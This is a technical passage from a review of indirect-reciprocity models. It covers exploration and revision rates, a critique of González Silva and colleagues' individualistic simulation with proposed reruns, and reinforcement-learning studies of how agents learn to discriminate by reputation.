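Disagreement sometimes rose along with cooperation. With an artificial discriminator, adaptive agents disagreed less under simple standing and stern judging but more under shunning, where nearly everyone had agreed that everyone was bad and good reputations therefore introduced disagreement.

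Pires and Santos also let adaptive agents judge the artificial agent by the same norm as everyone else. This made cooperation easier under simple standing and stern judging but harder under shunning. Under stern judging, adaptive agents' opinions of one another remained no better than random, so the artificial agent sustained cooperation without resolving their disagreements.

### How often agents try something new

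Random exploration resembles having a small committed minority of every strategy. If 10% of updates are random and there are four strategies, each keeps roughly 2.5% of the population even when selection strongly favours the others. Unlike committed agents, the individuals who make up this share keep changing.

The effect of frequent exploration depends on which strategies the population would otherwise use most of the time. In one example, 50 agents with b = 5, c = 1, public assessment and error rates of 1% can use the usual three strategies or a fourth, which is to help only bad recipients. Under image scoring and simple standing, frequent exploration increases cooperation because it ends long periods of defection. Under stern judging and shunning, it slightly reduces cooperation by disturbing populations in which nearly everyone discriminates. Stern judging still produces the most cooperation.

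These effects appear once exploration exceeds about one in 500 updates. If almost every update is random, cooperation approaches 50% under every norm. One strategy always helps, one never does, and the other two help opposite groups, so agents choosing among them at random help half the time. Cooperation near 50% in a model with very frequent exploration may therefore result from random strategy choice rather than reputation.

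Exploration also makes stubbornness harder to model. If agents copy one another half as often but explore as often as before, a larger share of their strategy changes is random. Cooperation could then rise under simple standing and fall under stern judging, even though the modeller only meant to make agents more stubborn.

### Testing the revision rate

A modeller can test whether a result depends on stubbornness by halving and doubling the revision rate, ideally scaling copying and exploration together and adjusting the length of the run so that agents make the same number of revisions. If long-run cooperation changes, reputations may not be settling between revisions. Scaling copying alone then shows whether the balance between copying and exploration matters. Permanently committed agents don't respond to either change, so the modeller needs to test the effect of their share separately.

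The run must also be long enough for stubborn agents to have a chance to change. If an agent revises with probability r in each round, the chance that it has never revised after T rounds is (1 − r)^T. At r = 0.001, 61% of agents haven't revised after 500 rounds, and this falls to 1% only after about 4,600 rounds. Even then, many agents will have compared payoffs and kept their strategy, and rare shifts between defection and cooperation can take far longer.

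Another way to check whether runs are long enough is to start some with only defectors and others with only discriminators. If exploration allows every strategy to return but the two sets of runs still have different average rates of cooperation, the runs are too short to give a reliable long-run average.

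## Reading a simulation that varies visibility, stubbornness and required cooperation

González Silva and colleagues (2021), in *A mechanism of Individualistic Indirect Reciprocity with internal and external dynamics*, varied visibility, stubbornness and required cooperation in a single model and found that discriminators prevailed in most cases. A journal version followed in 2024. The model is small enough to check by hand. Discriminators may have prevailed because discrimination suits most of the conditions tested, or because the rule by which agents change strategy moves them to the values that count as discriminating, whatever they earn there.

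### How the program works

The simulation builds on one that Nowak and Sigmund ran in 1998, in which each agent has a strategy k and a score that rises or falls by 1. The new version has no inheritance. Agents keep their places for the whole run and adjust k in response to their own experience, so the model is called individualistic.

Three settings control a run. Visibility V is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. Cooperation demand CD determines what donors do when they don't know the score. Obstinacy O determines how much experience an agent needs before it changes its strategy.

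1. Give each of 100 agents a strategy k between −5 and 6.
2. Draw a donor and a recipient.
3. With probability V, the donor knows the recipient's score and helps if its own k is no higher than that score.
4. Otherwise the donor compares its k with CD instead, and helps if k is no higher.
5. Update the donor's score.
6. Let the recipient adjust its k, if its obstinacy allows.
7. Repeat for about 200 steps.

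V takes 11 values from 0 to 1, and O and CD each take 7 values from 0 to 6, which gives 11 × 7 × 7 = 539 settings.

Suppose that CD is 3 and nobody knows Eve's score. Ben, with k = 0, helps her, and Dev, with k = 5, refuses. If CD rises to 5, Dev has to help her too. In effect, donors treat a recipient whose score is unknown as if it were CD. CD is meant to represent pressure to cooperate, but a society that trusts strangers more would look the same in this program, so the results can't separate the effects of compulsion from the effects of trust.

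The program classifies agents by their k. If k starts out evenly spread over its 12 values, the three types are not equally common.

| Type | Values of k | Share at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | −5 to −2 | 4 of 12, or 33% |
| Discriminators | −1 to 1 | 3 of 12, or 25% |
| Defectors | 2 to 6 | 5 of 12, or 42% |

These labels are looser than the usual ones. In the 1998 simulation, only k = −5 and k = 6 ignored the recipient's score, so ten of the twelve strategies discriminated to some degree. Under these labels, an agent with k = 2 counts as a defector, although it helps anyone known to have a score of 2 or more. Discriminators also differ in how they treat a newcomer whose score is 0, since an agent with k = −1 helps and an agent with k = 1 refuses.

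### Recipients change, donors do not

An agent in this model changes its strategy only when it is the recipient. Its k moves one step further from zero when it is helped and one step back when it is refused.

| Agent | k before | k after being helped | k after being refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| Dev | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Help thus makes Uma more generous and Dev more demanding, while refusal makes both more moderate. The rule is based on the idea that an agent who profits has reason to follow the same strategy more strongly. But whether Dev is helped depends on the donor's k and Dev's own score, and his present strategy may have had little to do with either.

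The size of an agent's payoff does not affect how it updates its strategy, although the abstract describes agents as reinforcing a strategy "to the extent to which it makes a profit". An agent moves one step whether the benefit b is 2 or 200, and the cost c that it loses as a donor never affects its k. With the same random numbers, multiplying c by ten would give the same strategies at every step.

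The condition q > c/b therefore can't appear in this model. It does appear in *Simulación y modelado del fenómeno cooperación*, an undated conference abstract from the same group by González Silva, Gonzalez Silva and Juárez López. The abstract describes a program for indirect reciprocity in which cooperation takes hold if the probability of knowing a reputation exceeds c/b. Both programs simulate cooperation, but they use different mechanisms, so the conference program's agreement with theory doesn't support the individualistic model.

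Because agents here don't copy or inherit strategies, "prevail" also has a weaker meaning than in the preceding sections. It means that many agents have ended up with k between −1 and 1. Nobody has shown that these discriminators earn more than others or could keep out defectors.

### What the runs produced

González Silva and colleagues sorted the 539 runs into nine clusters with similar outcomes. Discriminators dominate four of the clusters, which together contain 359 runs (67%).

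| Conditions | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Most settings | Discriminators prevail |
| Low visibility and high cooperation demand | Cooperators appear, which they generally do not elsewhere |
| Unknown reputations, high obstinacy and high cooperation demand | A heterogeneous society |

The abstract of the journal version puts the stress elsewhere, on defectors who exploit high demand.

The figure of 359 covers very different populations, including cluster 4, where discriminators make up only 40–50% of agents. That is well above their starting share of 25%, but at least half the population belongs to the other two types. To find how often discriminators form a majority, a reader needs their share in each run.

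The description of cluster 9 fits 119 settings, but the cluster contains 166 runs, so at least 47 runs don't meet its stated conditions. The paper also describes cluster 7 in two incompatible ways, so no conclusion should rely on that cluster until someone has examined its runs.

A cluster is only a group of runs that ended similarly, so explaining why they did requires going back to the rules.

### A walk towards zero or away from it

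Let p be the probability that a recipient gets help. Ignoring obstinacy, an agent's distance from zero, |k|, grows with probability p at each turn as recipient and shrinks with probability 1 − p. If p is above one half, agents tend to move away from zero, and the population polarises as those with negative k become more extreme cooperators and those with positive k become more extreme defectors. If p is below one half, agents collect near zero, where the program counts them as discriminators.

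This explanation is an inference from the rules. It does, however, account for the main pattern, and the starting value of p is easy to calculate. If all scores start at 0, as in the 1998 program, a donor who knows the recipient's score helps if its k is 0 or less, which is true of six values in twelve. A donor who doesn't know the score helps if its k is at most CD, which is true of 6 + CD values in twelve. Hence

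p = V × 6/12 + (1 − V) × (6 + CD)/12 = ½ + (1 − V) × CD/12.

The paper doesn't make clear, in either comparison, whether an agent helps when its k equals the number it is compared with. If the agent doesn't help, each group of helpers has one fewer value of k, and p is 1/12 lower. The table gives p for both cases.

| Visibility V | CD = 0 | CD = 3 | CD = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% or 42% | 75% or 67% | 100% or 92% |
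| 0.5 | 50% or 42% | 63% or 54% | 75% or 67% |
| 1 | 50% or 42% | 50% or 42% | 50% or 42% |

Only low visibility combined with high demand raises p far above one half, and González Silva and colleagues report cooperators under these conditions. Agents who start as cooperators stay that way under these conditions because they keep receiving help. Demand has no effect at full visibility, because donors consult CD only when they don't know a score.

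The uncertain detail, whether equality is enough for help, changes where p starts in a large part of the grid. If equality is enough, 420 settings start with p above one half, 119 start at exactly one half, and none starts below. If it isn't, 259 start above, 259 below and 21 at one half. The strict version fits more easily with the finding that discriminators dominate 359 runs. Under the lenient version, something else would have to bring agents to zero, such as a later fall in helping or a special rule at zero.

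### Why one average is not enough

The starting value of p applies to everybody only while all scores are 0. Once scores differ, so do the chances of getting help.

Suppose that V = 1, scores accumulate through the run, and donors help anyone whose score is at least their own k. Uma starts with k = −5, helps everyone and soon has a score of 5. The 92% of the starting population with k below 6 then help her. Dev starts with k = 6, refuses everyone and sinks to a score of −5, so only the 8% with k = −5 help him. Uma should therefore stay at the cooperative end, while refusals should pull Dev towards zero.

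High visibility should therefore reduce the number of defectors but leave at least a core of cooperators. This fits poorly with the report that cooperators generally appear only when visibility is low. The core might be too small to be noticeable in a cluster's description, since agents with k = −5 make up only a twelfth of the starting population. Agents with k between −4 and −1 have less secure scores, because they lose a point each time they refuse a recipient. Alternatively, the code may differ from the printed rules. A record of where agents with each starting k end up at V = 1 would show which explanation is right.

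Strategies also feed back on p. If Dev's strategy drops from 6 to 0, he begins to help people with good scores, and p rises for them. If an agent's strategy drifts from −3 to 0, it stops helping people with scores between −3 and −1, and p falls. So the formula gives only the direction in which a population first moves, and that direction may change later.

### What obstinacy adds

An agent with obstinacy n needs a corresponding amount of experience in one direction before its k moves a single step. Suppose it keeps a running tally, adding 1 when someone helps it and subtracting 1 when someone refuses. It moves when the tally reaches n or −n, and then starts again from 0. The odds that it moves outwards instead of inwards are

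(p/(1 − p))ⁿ.

At p = 0.6 these odds are 1.5 to 1 for an agent that reacts to every encounter, and 11.4 to 1 for one with n = 6. An obstinate agent draws on more experience before it moves, so chance affects it less and it is less likely to move against the prevailing tendency, but it also moves much less often.

A programmer could instead require n identical experiences in a row. This sounds like the same rule but gives different numbers, shown here for p = 0.6.

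| Obstinacy n | Odds of moving outwards, tally | Encounters per move, tally | Odds of moving outwards, unbroken run | Encounters per move, unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 25 | 7.9 | 45 |

Obstinacy therefore makes a population more uniform in its movement towards zero or towards the extremes, given enough time, but it can leave agents close to where they started within a fixed number of steps. At p = 0.4, an agent that starts at k = 3 takes about 13 encounters on average to reach zero with a tally of n = 1, and about 90 with n = 6. At p = 0.5, the averages are 30 and 1,080.

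Whether 200 steps are enough depends on how many encounters each step contains, which the paper doesn't give.

| Encounters per step | Average turns as recipient in 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 200 |
| 125, as in one generation of the 1998 program | 250 |

With one encounter per step, about 13% of agents are never recipients, and fewer than 2% are recipients six times or more. Hardly anyone with an obstinacy of 6 could change strategy, so the final shares would be the same as the starting shares: 33% cooperators, 25% discriminators and 42% defectors. Anyone who looked only at the final shares would conclude that the simulation had produced a heterogeneous society.

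The group's conference abstract reports that its simulation settled within 100 iterations, which is some evidence that 200 steps are enough when agents react to every encounter. It is weak evidence for obstinate agents, who may need dozens of encounters to change k by one step. A flat line on a plot doesn't show that the simulation has settled either, because agents that rarely change k also produce one.

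In the model as printed, obstinacies of 0 and 1 have the same effect. This is probably an oversight, but it is useful because it gives the grid 77 pairs of runs that differ only by chance. If the two members of a pair often end up in different clusters, one run per setting is not enough. González Silva and colleagues could check this with their existing runs.

### Defectors who have to help

The labels are easiest to test in the corner of the grid where V = 0 and CD = 6. No donor there knows any score, so every donor compares its k with 6. If donors help when the two are equal, everybody helps, including agents with k = 6.

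Then p is 1, and nobody ever receives a refusal. Agents with negative k move to −5, and agents with positive k move to 6. If agents with k = 0 stay there, the population ends with 42% cooperators, 8% discriminators and 50% defectors. All the agents behave identically despite this apparent division, since even the defectors never refuse anyone.

In this corner, defectors can't exploit high demand, since they give as much help as they receive. If equality isn't enough, agents with k = 6 refuse to help, while everyone else has to help them. They would then be exploiters, and the journal abstract's emphasis would be justified. However, as more agents reach k = 6, p falls and some of them move back.

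Exploitation depends less on this detail when demand is slightly lower. At V = 0 and CD = 4, agents with k = 6 refuse and those with k of 3 or less help under either version. The claim about defectors may well be right for such settings, but to establish it, a modeller has to report how often each type helps, because behaviour can't be inferred from k alone once CD overrides it.

The final shares in this corner also help show whether the simulation ran long enough. With enough encounters, the share of discriminators should fall from 25% to about 8% when equality suffices. If it is still near 25% at high obstinacy, the heterogeneous society is mostly the starting mixture, because agents have not had time to change strategy.

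### What happens at zero

According to the text, agents with k = 0 move, but in the printed update table they stay where they are. This discrepancy matters more than any other gap in the description because zero lies in the middle of the range that counts as discriminating.

If k = 0 is frozen, an agent that reaches it can never leave. Any agent that is refused often enough eventually reaches it, even when p is well above one half, so the rule itself makes discriminators an end state. If agents at k = 0 can move, they leave whenever someone helps them, and the final mixture depends on p.

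The next table compares the two cases with p fixed and obstinacy set to 1, assuming that an agent who leaves zero is equally likely to go to 1 or −1.

| Chance of help p | Average encounters before an agent at k = 3 reaches zero | Discriminators in the long run if zero is frozen | Discriminators in the long run if agents leave zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 100% | 31% |
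| 0.6 | 105 | 100% | 9% |
| 0.7 | about 640 | 100% | 2% |
| 0.8 | about 9,000 | 100% | under 1% |

If agents who reach k = 0 stay there, p = 0.5 no longer separates the settings where discriminators take over from those that polarise in a run of limited length. At p = 0.6 agents tend to move outwards, but an agent starting at k = 3 still reaches zero after about 105 encounters on average. If each agent has 200 turns as recipient, discriminators will therefore take over in many settings where the rules otherwise favour polarisation.

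Some runs ended with no spread in k, meaning that every agent had the same strategy. This suggests that zero is frozen, because agents who move whenever they are helped would keep spreading out. It doesn't prove it, because if nobody helps anybody, p is 0 and agents stay at zero even under the version in which help would move them.

If a recipient's score must exceed k to receive help, an agent with k = 0 refuses recipients known to have a score of 0. It then behaves like an agent with k = 1 in the 1998 program, where a population that all used k = 1 never began to cooperate. A run that ends with 100 discriminators may therefore have nearly universal help or none. The rate of helping in the zero-spread runs would show which occurred.

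If zero were frozen, the shares of the other two types would also be limited, which provides another check without new runs. No agent could cross from negative to positive k or back. Cooperators could come only from the five negative starting values, so they could make up at most 42% of a population on average, while the six positive values would limit defectors to 50%. With 100 agents and random starting strategies, chance would shift these limits by about 5 percentage points in either direction, so a run with 65% cooperators would be almost impossible.

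If agents can cross zero, the scale itself, rather than anything in the agents' behaviour, favours defectors when p is high, because it extends to 6 on one side but only to −5 on the other. At p = 0.7 the mixture would eventually contain 69% defectors and 29% cooperators. A modeller could remove this difference by extending the lower end to −6 or shortening the upper end to 5.

### How much one symbol can matter

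Details of this kind have overturned a published result on cooperation before. In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) rebuilt a 2001 model by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod in which each agent has a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. An agent helps another if the difference between their tags is no greater than the helper's tolerance. The helper loses 0.1 and the other agent gains 1. The 2001 paper had concluded that helping those with sufficiently similar tags could establish cooperation without reciprocity.

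Edmonds and Hales wrote two independent versions of the program, whose results matched each other but not the original's. With two chances to help per generation, agents helped 4.3% of the time in the original and 42.6% of the time in the new versions. The difference came from how the programs settled ties when agents competed to reproduce. The original had apparently given every tie to the agent whose turn it was, while the new versions settled ties at random.

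They then changed other details, each time averaging 30 runs of 30,000 generations. These are the results with three chances to help per generation.

| Version | Rate of helping |
|---|---|
| Help if the difference in tags is at most the tolerance | 73.7% |
| Help only if the difference is less than the tolerance | 0.0% |
| As in the first row, but with every tolerance fixed at zero | 75.3% |
| As in the first row, but with slight random changes when tags are copied | 4.0% |

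When Edmonds and Hales replaced ≤ with <, cooperation disappeared at every setting they tried. Under the original rule, an agent with zero tolerance still had to help anyone with an identical tag, so no agent could refuse its own clones. That obligation produced the cooperation. Tolerance contributed nothing, as the third row shows, and little help remained once copied tags were no longer exactly alike. Edmonds and Hales therefore narrowed the claim to "compulsory donation" among agents with identical tags.

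The case of V = 0 and CD = 6 is a close parallel, because there too the rules may leave no agent able to refuse, depending on a single symbol. This does not mean that the result of González Silva and colleagues will fail in the same way. In their model the symbol shifts p by a twelfth, which matters a great deal when p is near one half and much less when p is 0.8.

Edmonds and Hales also show why sensible-looking output is weak evidence that a program matches its description. In the original model's tables, helping rose smoothly with the number of encounters and fell smoothly as its cost increased. Only a comparison with independently written code revealed what caused these patterns.

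### The reruns that would settle it

González Silva and colleagues report no repeat runs, so each point of the grid comes from a single run with 100 agents. If strategies are drawn at random, the initial number of discriminators alone varies from about 17 to 33 between runs. Near p = ½, small early differences can also grow, because agents who drift in one direction change p for the others. Thirty runs per setting, the number Edmonds and Hales used, would be a reasonable minimum.

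Each of the doubts about the model corresponds to a change of one or two lines in the code.

| Change to the program | What the result would settle |
|---|---|
| Let agents with k = 0 move when helped | If discriminators lose most of their 359 runs, the frozen zero produced their dominance |
| Run both comparisons with < and with ≤ | Whether the boundaries between clusters depend on how equality is treated |
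| Fix the number of encounters per agent, then run ten times as long | Whether mixed societies at high obstinacy are outcomes or unfinished runs |
| Start every agent at k = 6, then at k = −5 | Whether the final mixture depends on anything except where agents began |
| Record who helps whom, by type | Whether "defectors" refuse and "discriminators" help |
| Give strangers an assumed score, and separately oblige a random share of donors to help | Whether trust and compulsion have different effects |
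| Make the chance of changing k depend on payoff, including the cost of helping | Whether discriminators still prevail when helping has a price |

The last change matters most for using the study as evidence about reputation. In the published model, a population spreads out or contracts as people become more extreme after being helped and more moderate after being refused. This is a possible account of how attitudes form, and experiments could test it. The model could provide evidence that discriminators outcompete defectors only if its agents did better or worse by discriminating and responded to the difference.

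An ordinary computer can run all the simulations in well under a day. Thirty runs at each of 539 settings make 16,170 runs. Each run has 200 steps with 100 encounters per step, which gives about 320 million encounters in total, and each encounter involves a few comparisons and additions.

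## Letting agents learn to discriminate by trial and error

In González Silva and colleagues' simulation, agents changed strategy whenever someone helped or refused them, regardless of what their own strategy had earned. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries actions, receives a reward after each one and comes to prefer those that have earned more. It has no successful neighbour to copy, so to become a discriminator it must discover for itself that helping now brings help from strangers later, despite the immediate loss.

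### How a learner comes to value helping

Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table with a number for each action in each situation. This number, the Q-value, estimates the total reward that will follow from the action. After each encounter, the agent corrects the entry it used:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation − old value).

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but with a small probability ε it acts at random, so it keeps testing the alternative.

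Suppose that Ada learns among discriminators under simple standing, with b = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Both players in an encounter choose at the same time. Ada starts with a good reputation, and her Q-values all start at zero. If she helps a good partner, she receives 3 and gives up 1, so her Q-value for helping rises to 0.2. If she refuses, she keeps the full 3, and her Q-value for refusing rises to 0.3, so refusing looks better at first. Her Q-values begin to reflect the value of a good reputation only after she has spent some time with a bad one and others have refused her. With enough experience, helping settles at 20 and refusing at 18.3.

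Ada can learn this only if the situations in her table include her own reputation. If they included only her partner's, the next situation would look the same whether she had helped or refused, and her Q-values would reflect only the payoff she gives up by helping.

### Why learners who start together tend to defect

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten Q-learners with public reputations under stern judging. Each run had 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters. When b was five times c, the learners cooperated barely more than under a norm that calls everyone bad. A model in which agents copy one another predicts about 70% cooperation in the same situation. Even when b was ten times c, the learners reached only about 40% cooperation.

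This probably happens because agents learn to refuse before they can learn that a good reputation is rewarded. Inexperienced learners act almost at random, so a good reputation brings no more help than a bad one, and each learner finds that refusing to help saves c. Once everyone refuses, a good reputation brings no reward for them to discover.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to replace some learners with fixed discriminators, and cooperation jumped when these made up 20% of the population. The earlier reasoning about the minimum share of discriminators explains this figure. A reputation lasts for one encounter here, so helping is worthwhile if γb times the chance of meeting a discriminator exceeds c. With two fixed discriminators among ten agents, a learner meets one in 2/9 of its encounters, so the product is 0.99 × 5 × 2/9 = 1.1, just above c = 1. With only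 one fixed discriminator, the product would be 0.55. The learners themselves then began to discriminate, which made helping even more worthwhile.

The other remedy was a bonus for "introspection", based on the payoff an agent would get from meeting a copy of itself. An agent that helps its copy earns b − c, while a defector earns nothing. The bonus alone raised cooperation to 75% at most, because learners disagreed about what the labels meant. Some helped partners labelled good and refused those labelled bad, and others did the reverse. Under stern judging either convention works if everyone adopts it, but a mixture doesn't. Adding 5% fixed discriminators to the bonus brought cooperation to at least 90%. (Anyone who reuses the bonus should check its weight in the code. The printed formula and the discussion disagree about whether a higher weight means more introspection or less.)

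The task became much harder when learners also had to assign the reputations, because judging others brought them no direct reward. Even with half the population fixed, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the bonus raised cooperation to 80%, and in about three quarters of cases the learners settled on image scoring. Learners may therefore converge on a rule that does badly in most of the stability analyses, perhaps because a label based only on the last act is easier to learn.

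Later work is more encouraging about starting from defection. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* reports simulations in which Q-learners that began as defectors could reach each of the leading eight strategies when the matching norm was in force. Chance helps them escape defection because they update from a limited batch of encounters, and a lucky batch can make helping look better than it has been so far. In a simpler game with two stable outcomes, the rate of such escapes falls exponentially as batch size increases. A modeller who uses large batches to get smoother learning curves may therefore trap the population in defection.

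### Judging partners by results

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed that an agent that can't see its partner's actions at all should use its own rewards to decide whether to cooperate. The agent first learns a selfish strategy, which maximises its own reward, and a cooperative one, which maximises the sum of both players' rewards. It then cooperates as long as its average reward stays above a threshold between what it would earn with a cooperative partner and what it would earn with a selfish one.

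In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator averages 2 with another cooperator and −1 with a defector. If the threshold lies a tenth of the way down from 2 to −1, the agent cooperates while its average is above 1.7.

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the threshold rule in a game where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1, but if it's left to swim across the lake, it matures and is worth 3 to the other agent. Agents that used the rule left young fish for cooperative partners but soon stopped doing so for greedy ones.

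The rule works poorly when the harm from defection is rare and large. In a version of the video game Pong, a player who scored gained 1 point and the opponent lost 2, so cooperating meant not scoring. Partners of the threshold agents did 3.3 points better by cooperating than by defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer then raised the loss to 20 but let it occur only a tenth of the time, which left the average loss unchanged. Partners then did 5.7 points better by defecting, because over 1,000 time steps the agents often failed to notice the defection in time.

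These are games between two fixed partners. In a population, an agent can infer from a low average reward that someone has defected, but not whom to refuse next.

### One observer per game

In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (2026), Leung, Turrini and colleagues asked how much learners need to see of one another when they can choose their partners. In each round, every agent picks a partner, who can't decline, and the two play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. Each agent remembers the last act it knows of by every other agent, and uses these memories to choose partners and to decide whether to cooperate. Agents learn to do both by Q-learning, with a neural network instead of a table for choosing partners.

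When agents remembered only how others had treated them personally, cooperation failed. In a population of 30, one player exploiting the other soon became the most common result. Each agent starts one game per round and is chosen for one more on average, so it observes about two acts per round but has 29 others to keep track of. With so little information, agents kept returning to partners they knew, choosing only 1.5 different partners per episode on average, and their memories became misleading when a partner changed strategy.

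Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen third agent watch each game and remember what both players did, so each agent observes two more acts per round on average.

| Agents | Observers per game | Acts an agent learns of per round, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 2 | Mostly exploitation |
| 30 | 1 | 4 | Over 90% mutual cooperation |
| 50 | 1 | 4 | About 85% mutual cooperation |
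| 50 | 2 | 6 | Over 90% mutual cooperation |

Cooperation emerged at every population size tested, from 20 to 50, and declined slightly as the population grew. The number of observers probably has to rise with the population to maintain cooperation, as in Nowak and Sigmund's runs with ten observers, where cooperation fell much more steeply.

For the first 12,500 episodes, exploitation was about as common as mutual cooperation. Cooperation then rose sharply, and from episode 17,000 it accounted for more than 90% of games. By then most agents copied their partner's last recorded act, and most of the rest always cooperated. Leung and colleagues call the agents that copy Tit For Tat, but the act they copy may have been towards someone else, so in the terms used here they are discriminators who rely on image scoring.

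Partner choice probably contributes to this success, as it did in Roberts's model. The rate of random actions also matters because it affects how fast agents learn. The results above used a rate of 1%. At 0.5%, cooperation began to rise only around episode 25,000. At 5%, agents learned faster, but mutual cooperation stayed below 80% because more agents learned to always cooperate and the population was less able to resist defectors.

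### Changing the reward to favour good reputations

A designer who controls the training can also make a good reputation part of the reward. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 learners on a grid with four neighbours each. Every agent learns how to act and also how to rate its neighbours between 0 and 1. If P is the average of the ratings an agent has received, with recent ones counting more, its reward for training is

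β × payoff + (1 − β) × P × payoff.

When β = ½, a defector who earns 3 but has a reputation of 0.1 learns from a reward of 1.65, while a cooperator who earns 2 and has a reputation of 0.8 learns from a reward of 1.8. Cooperating therefore looks better, although it earned less in the game.

To test whether the changed reward was necessary, Ren and colleagues also trained agents who could see reputations but learned from their ordinary payoffs. Two of their Prisoner's Dilemmas are equivalent to donation games, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is easy to work out.

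| b/c | Agents see only neighbours' past acts | Agents see reputations | Reputations also change the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Seeing reputations was enough when helpers gave up little, but not when they gave up more. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners likewise did better at a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10 than at 5.

Ren and colleagues also penalised agents for rating a neighbour differently than other agents did. A small penalty worked best. In the hardest case they tested, giving agreement as much weight as payoffs led to the least cooperation.

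The high rates in the last column are weak evidence that reputation by itself sustains cooperation, because the training reward already makes a good reputation valuable. *The Reciprocity Gradient* raises this objection and adds that the published code defaults to a different formula, payoff + 4P, which rewards reputation even more directly. Agents on the grid also cooperate with all four neighbours or with none, so they can't help a good neighbour while refusing a bad one.

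Reputation can also promote cooperation without being part of the reward. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), it does so by changing how much weight agents give to different sources of information as they learn.

### Tracing reward through other agents' opinions

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (May 2026) keeps the reward unchanged but changes how the learner works out what caused it. Donors in its game give any amount from 0 to 1, and recipients then rate them publicly on the same scale. Suppose each unit given raises the recipient's payoff by b = 10 and lowers the donor's by c = 1, and Ada gives Ben 0.1 more than usual. Ben's rating of her rises by 0.08. If her reputation is the average of four ratings, it rises by 0.02. Cora responds to reputation and gives Ada 0.04 more when they meet, which raises Ada's payoff by 0.4, compared with the 0.1 she lost by giving Ben more.

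An ordinary learner sees only the gift and, much later, a slightly higher reward. By then, every other encounter has also affected its reward. The paper calls this the influence attribution problem. It gets worse with each further step, since Cora's gift to Ada also affects how others rate Cora.

The proposed method calculates the effect of each step and multiplies these effects along the chain, as in Ada's example. The learner can't look inside other agents, so it builds models of them.

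1. Play a batch of episodes with the real opponents, and record who met whom, what they gave and how they rated each other.
2. For each opponent, train one small neural network to predict its gifts and another to predict its ratings.
3. Replay the recorded pairings with these networks, now held fixed, in place of the opponents.
4. Calculate how a small change in the learner's own giving and rating would alter its total reward in the replay, adding up the effects along every chain of reputations.
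5. Adjust the learner's behaviour in the direction that raises the reward. Repeat the replay and adjustment, 50 times in the main test, and then return to step 1.

The main test had a learning agent, an agent that always defected, and an agent that gave more when both its own reputation and its partner's were high. To do well, the learner had to both give and rate selectively. It learned to do both in all 20 runs, averaging 2.225 per encounter, or 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark of 2.25.

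Three standard methods that learn from sampled rewards earned between 69% and 80% of the benchmark. In all 30 of their runs, the learner ended up giving the same amount to everyone and rating everyone alike. Ren and colleagues' method also ended in constant behaviour in this setting.

The 99% result is for a single learner that joins a population with settled rules. The opponents' responses to reputation never change, so the learner can always find a reward for a good reputation. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners had to create that reward together, which is much harder. The method also does not aim at cooperation as such. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against two opponents who used stern judging, the learner exploited partners in good standing because doing so earned a higher payoff.

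Pairs could also meet repeatedly within an episode, so direct reciprocity contributed. When each donor met each recipient only once, which is closer to pure indirect reciprocity, the learner earned 80% of the benchmark, compared with 62% to 69% for the standard methods. The learner still gave selectively in six of seven runs, but it rated everyone alike in all seven. Since all ratings were public, these tests also don't show how well the method performs when some records are missing.

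### Testing whether a learner discriminates

You can't tell from an agent's reward and cooperation rate whether it has learned to discriminate. The standard methods earned up to 80% of the benchmark while treating everyone alike. Against a different pair of opponents, the reciprocity gradient earned 104% of the benchmark by always cooperating.

A direct test is to stop the learning, switch off random actions and present the agent with partners who differ only in reputation.

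| What the agent has learned | Good partner | Bad partner | Unknown partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| To discriminate and trust strangers | Helps | Refuses | Helps |
| To discriminate and distrust strangers | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| To help always | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| To help never | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| To discriminate with the labels reversed | Refuses | Helps | Either |

The tester should run this once with the agent's own reputation good and once with it bad, because some strategies depend on the agent's reputation as well as its partner's. The tester should also check which label the population gives to agents who help. If that label is "bad", an agent that helps only "bad" partners is discriminating correctly, and the last row should not be read as a failure.

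The column for unknown partners doesn't apply to Leung and colleagues' agents, which store either "cooperated" or "defected" for everyone.

With a Q-table, the tester compares entries. If helping a bad partner is valued at 14.9 and refusing one at 15.0, the agent counts as a discriminator, but a few more encounters could reverse the order. The tester should report the size of the gap and how often the agent has updated each entry. When everyone intends to cooperate and 1% of actions are random, only one act in 200 is a defection. Agents then hardly ever meet a partner with a bad record, so what they learned about such partners may be out of date.

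When reputations are continuous, *The Reciprocity Gradient* evaluates the learner at 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and measures how much its giving varies. Variation near zero means that the learner treats everyone alike. Larger variation could mean that it sharply favors good partners, favors bad ones or responds erratically, so plotting its giving at all 21 values would help distinguish these cases.

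A final check is to train the same learners with reputations removed. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* shows that Q-learners can keep helping in a plain donation game, where refusing always pays more, if their initial Q-values are optimistic enough and

ε < 1 − √(c/b).

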